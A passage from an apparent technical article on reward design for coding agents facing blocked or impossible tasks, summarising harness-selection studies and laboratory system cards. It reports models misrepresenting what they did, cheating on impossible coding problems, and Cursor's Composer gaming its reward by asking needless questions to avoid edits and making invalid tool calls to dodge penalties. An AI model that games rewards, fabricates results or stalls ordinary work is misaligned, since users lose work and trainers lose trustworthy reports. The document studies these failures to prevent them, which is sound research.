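Before a long training run, a trainer can sample eight attempts at each of a few hundred impossible tasks and count the tasks where at least one attempt produces a report. If there are almost none, the agent needs examples or a clearer prompt before training.

### Recognizing a blocker without acting on it

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 study at Salesforce shows what happens when a score covers only one side of the table. They kept GPT-5.5's weights fixed and changed only its harness, including its prompts, control flow and rules for stopping. The study is still relevant to choosing rewards because they used scores to choose between harnesses.

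On 64 blocked command-line tasks, the agent recognized the blocker in 54 (84.4%) but handled only 26 correctly (40.6%). To be counted as correct, the agent had to write a file abandoning the task, give the right reason and not make up a result. Half of the 64 tasks belonged to the class that mixes contradictions with missing details, so stating an assumption might have been reasonable in some of the failures.

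They then let another copy of GPT-5.5 propose changes to the harness over eight rounds, and kept the version with the best score. One search counted only correctly handled blocked tasks. A separate search also counted completed feasible tasks, with equal weight per task. The results on held-out customer service tasks in a simulated shop were:

| | Initial harness | Selected for abstention alone | Selected for both |
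|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks completed | 19/32 (59.4%) | 9/32 (28.1%) | 19/32 (59.4%) |
| Blocked tasks handled correctly | 8/32 | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Feasible tasks wrongly abandoned | 0/32 | 0/32 | 0/32 |

Selecting for abstention alone raised correct handling from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for the search. That gain disappeared on new tasks, and the agent completed fewer than half as many feasible tasks as before. It formally abandoned none of the feasible tasks, so a trainer who watched only for false reports would have missed the decline.

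This happened even though the agent had become better at telling feasible tasks from blocked ones. In a separate test, the agent estimated how likely each task was to be feasible. With the initial harness, it gave a random feasible task a higher estimate than a random blocked one 63% of the time. With the harness selected for abstention alone, it did so 86% of the time.

Each of these results comes from one attempt per task, and the two searches started separately, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference. The gap was smaller on 45 feasible command-line tasks, where the harness selected for abstention alone averaged 55.6% over three runs and the other averaged 63.7%. No harness handled any of the 11 held-out shop tasks whose blocker appeared only during the work.

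Chen and colleagues also checked who wrote each report. In one condition, the harness could write the abandonment file itself, and 53 of the 64 blocked command-line tasks ended with a valid file. The agent wrote none of them, so it scored 0. This check matters even more during training, because rewarding a report that the harness wrote would reinforce whatever the agent was doing, including fabricating a result.

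If the score is the sum of the two sides, a harness that handles 11 more blocked tasks but completes 10 fewer feasible ones still scores higher. Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule in HERA, which also changes only the harness. They adopted a new version only if it raised correct stops or the share of pairs with both tasks right, and lowered neither. With the final harness, correct stops also rose by an average of 15.3 points across 19 other models.

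### What laboratories have published

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that needed network or hardware access the model didn't have, or that were too large for it to solve. In others, OpenAI disabled tools or removed something from the request, such as the image that a question was about.

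OpenAI then measured how often the models' replies misrepresented what they had done:

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

These are large improvements, though this training is not the only difference between the two models. On a general benchmark of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%.

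The system card gives no reward amounts and doesn't report how often the model wrongly called a feasible task infeasible. It also groups tasks that are too large for the model with tasks that lack a prerequisite, although the model should report infeasibility only for the second kind.

OpenAI's list of coding obstacles includes no contradictions, which may be why GPT-5 still passed 54% of Zhong and colleagues' repository tasks with conflicting tests. A trainer can't count on practice with missing files to teach an agent about conflicting requirements.

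In its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeats the deception tests and adds a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Anthropic's published figures on impossible coding problems come from evaluation, not training. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

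### Which entry causes which bad habit

If even one reward is set wrong, an agent can settle on the same response for every task. The average rewards below assume 900 clear, 80 ambiguous and 20 impossible tasks, with someone available to answer questions. An agent that always gives the right response and writes working code averages 0.992, while one that always writes silent code averages 0.904.

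| Habit | Faulty entry | Average with the original table | Average with the faulty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | A needless question costs nothing | 0.716 | 0.992 |
| State assumptions on every task | An assumption on a clear task earns 1 | 0.776 | 0.956 |
| Always report | A wrong report earns 0.3 | −0.470 | 0.314 |

If asking questions carries no penalty, an agent that always asks earns as much as one with perfect judgment. If stating needless assumptions carries no penalty, an agent earns more by stating assumptions with every program than by writing code without them. Always reporting that the specification is impossible earns only 0.314, but that is still more than an agent whose programs work a quarter of the time would earn by always writing code without comment. Granite abstained every time at a reward of 0.3, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

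Cursor's commercial coding model, Composer, drifted towards always asking. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward came from the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

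The same thing can happen with the table here if the trainer adds a penalty for failed programs. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the agent solves a task with probability s. Writing code then earns 1.5s − 0.5 on average, which is below 0 when s is less than one third. An unanswered question earns 0, so the agent does better by asking one on any task this hard, even a clear one. To prevent this, the trainer should penalize a needless question that ends the attempt at least as much as a failed program.

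A model can also learn to produce an outcome that the reward table leaves out. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt couldn't earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A trainer who discards timeouts or badly formatted reports may let a model avoid negative rewards in the same way.

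An agent can also hedge within one reply, by delivering a program as complete and adding that the task may be impossible. It should earn the lower of the rewards for those two responses. Otherwise, it could collect the reward for reporting an impossible task without deciding whether the task is impossible. An agent that clearly labels its program as a partial result isn't hedging, because it has already said that the task is not complete.
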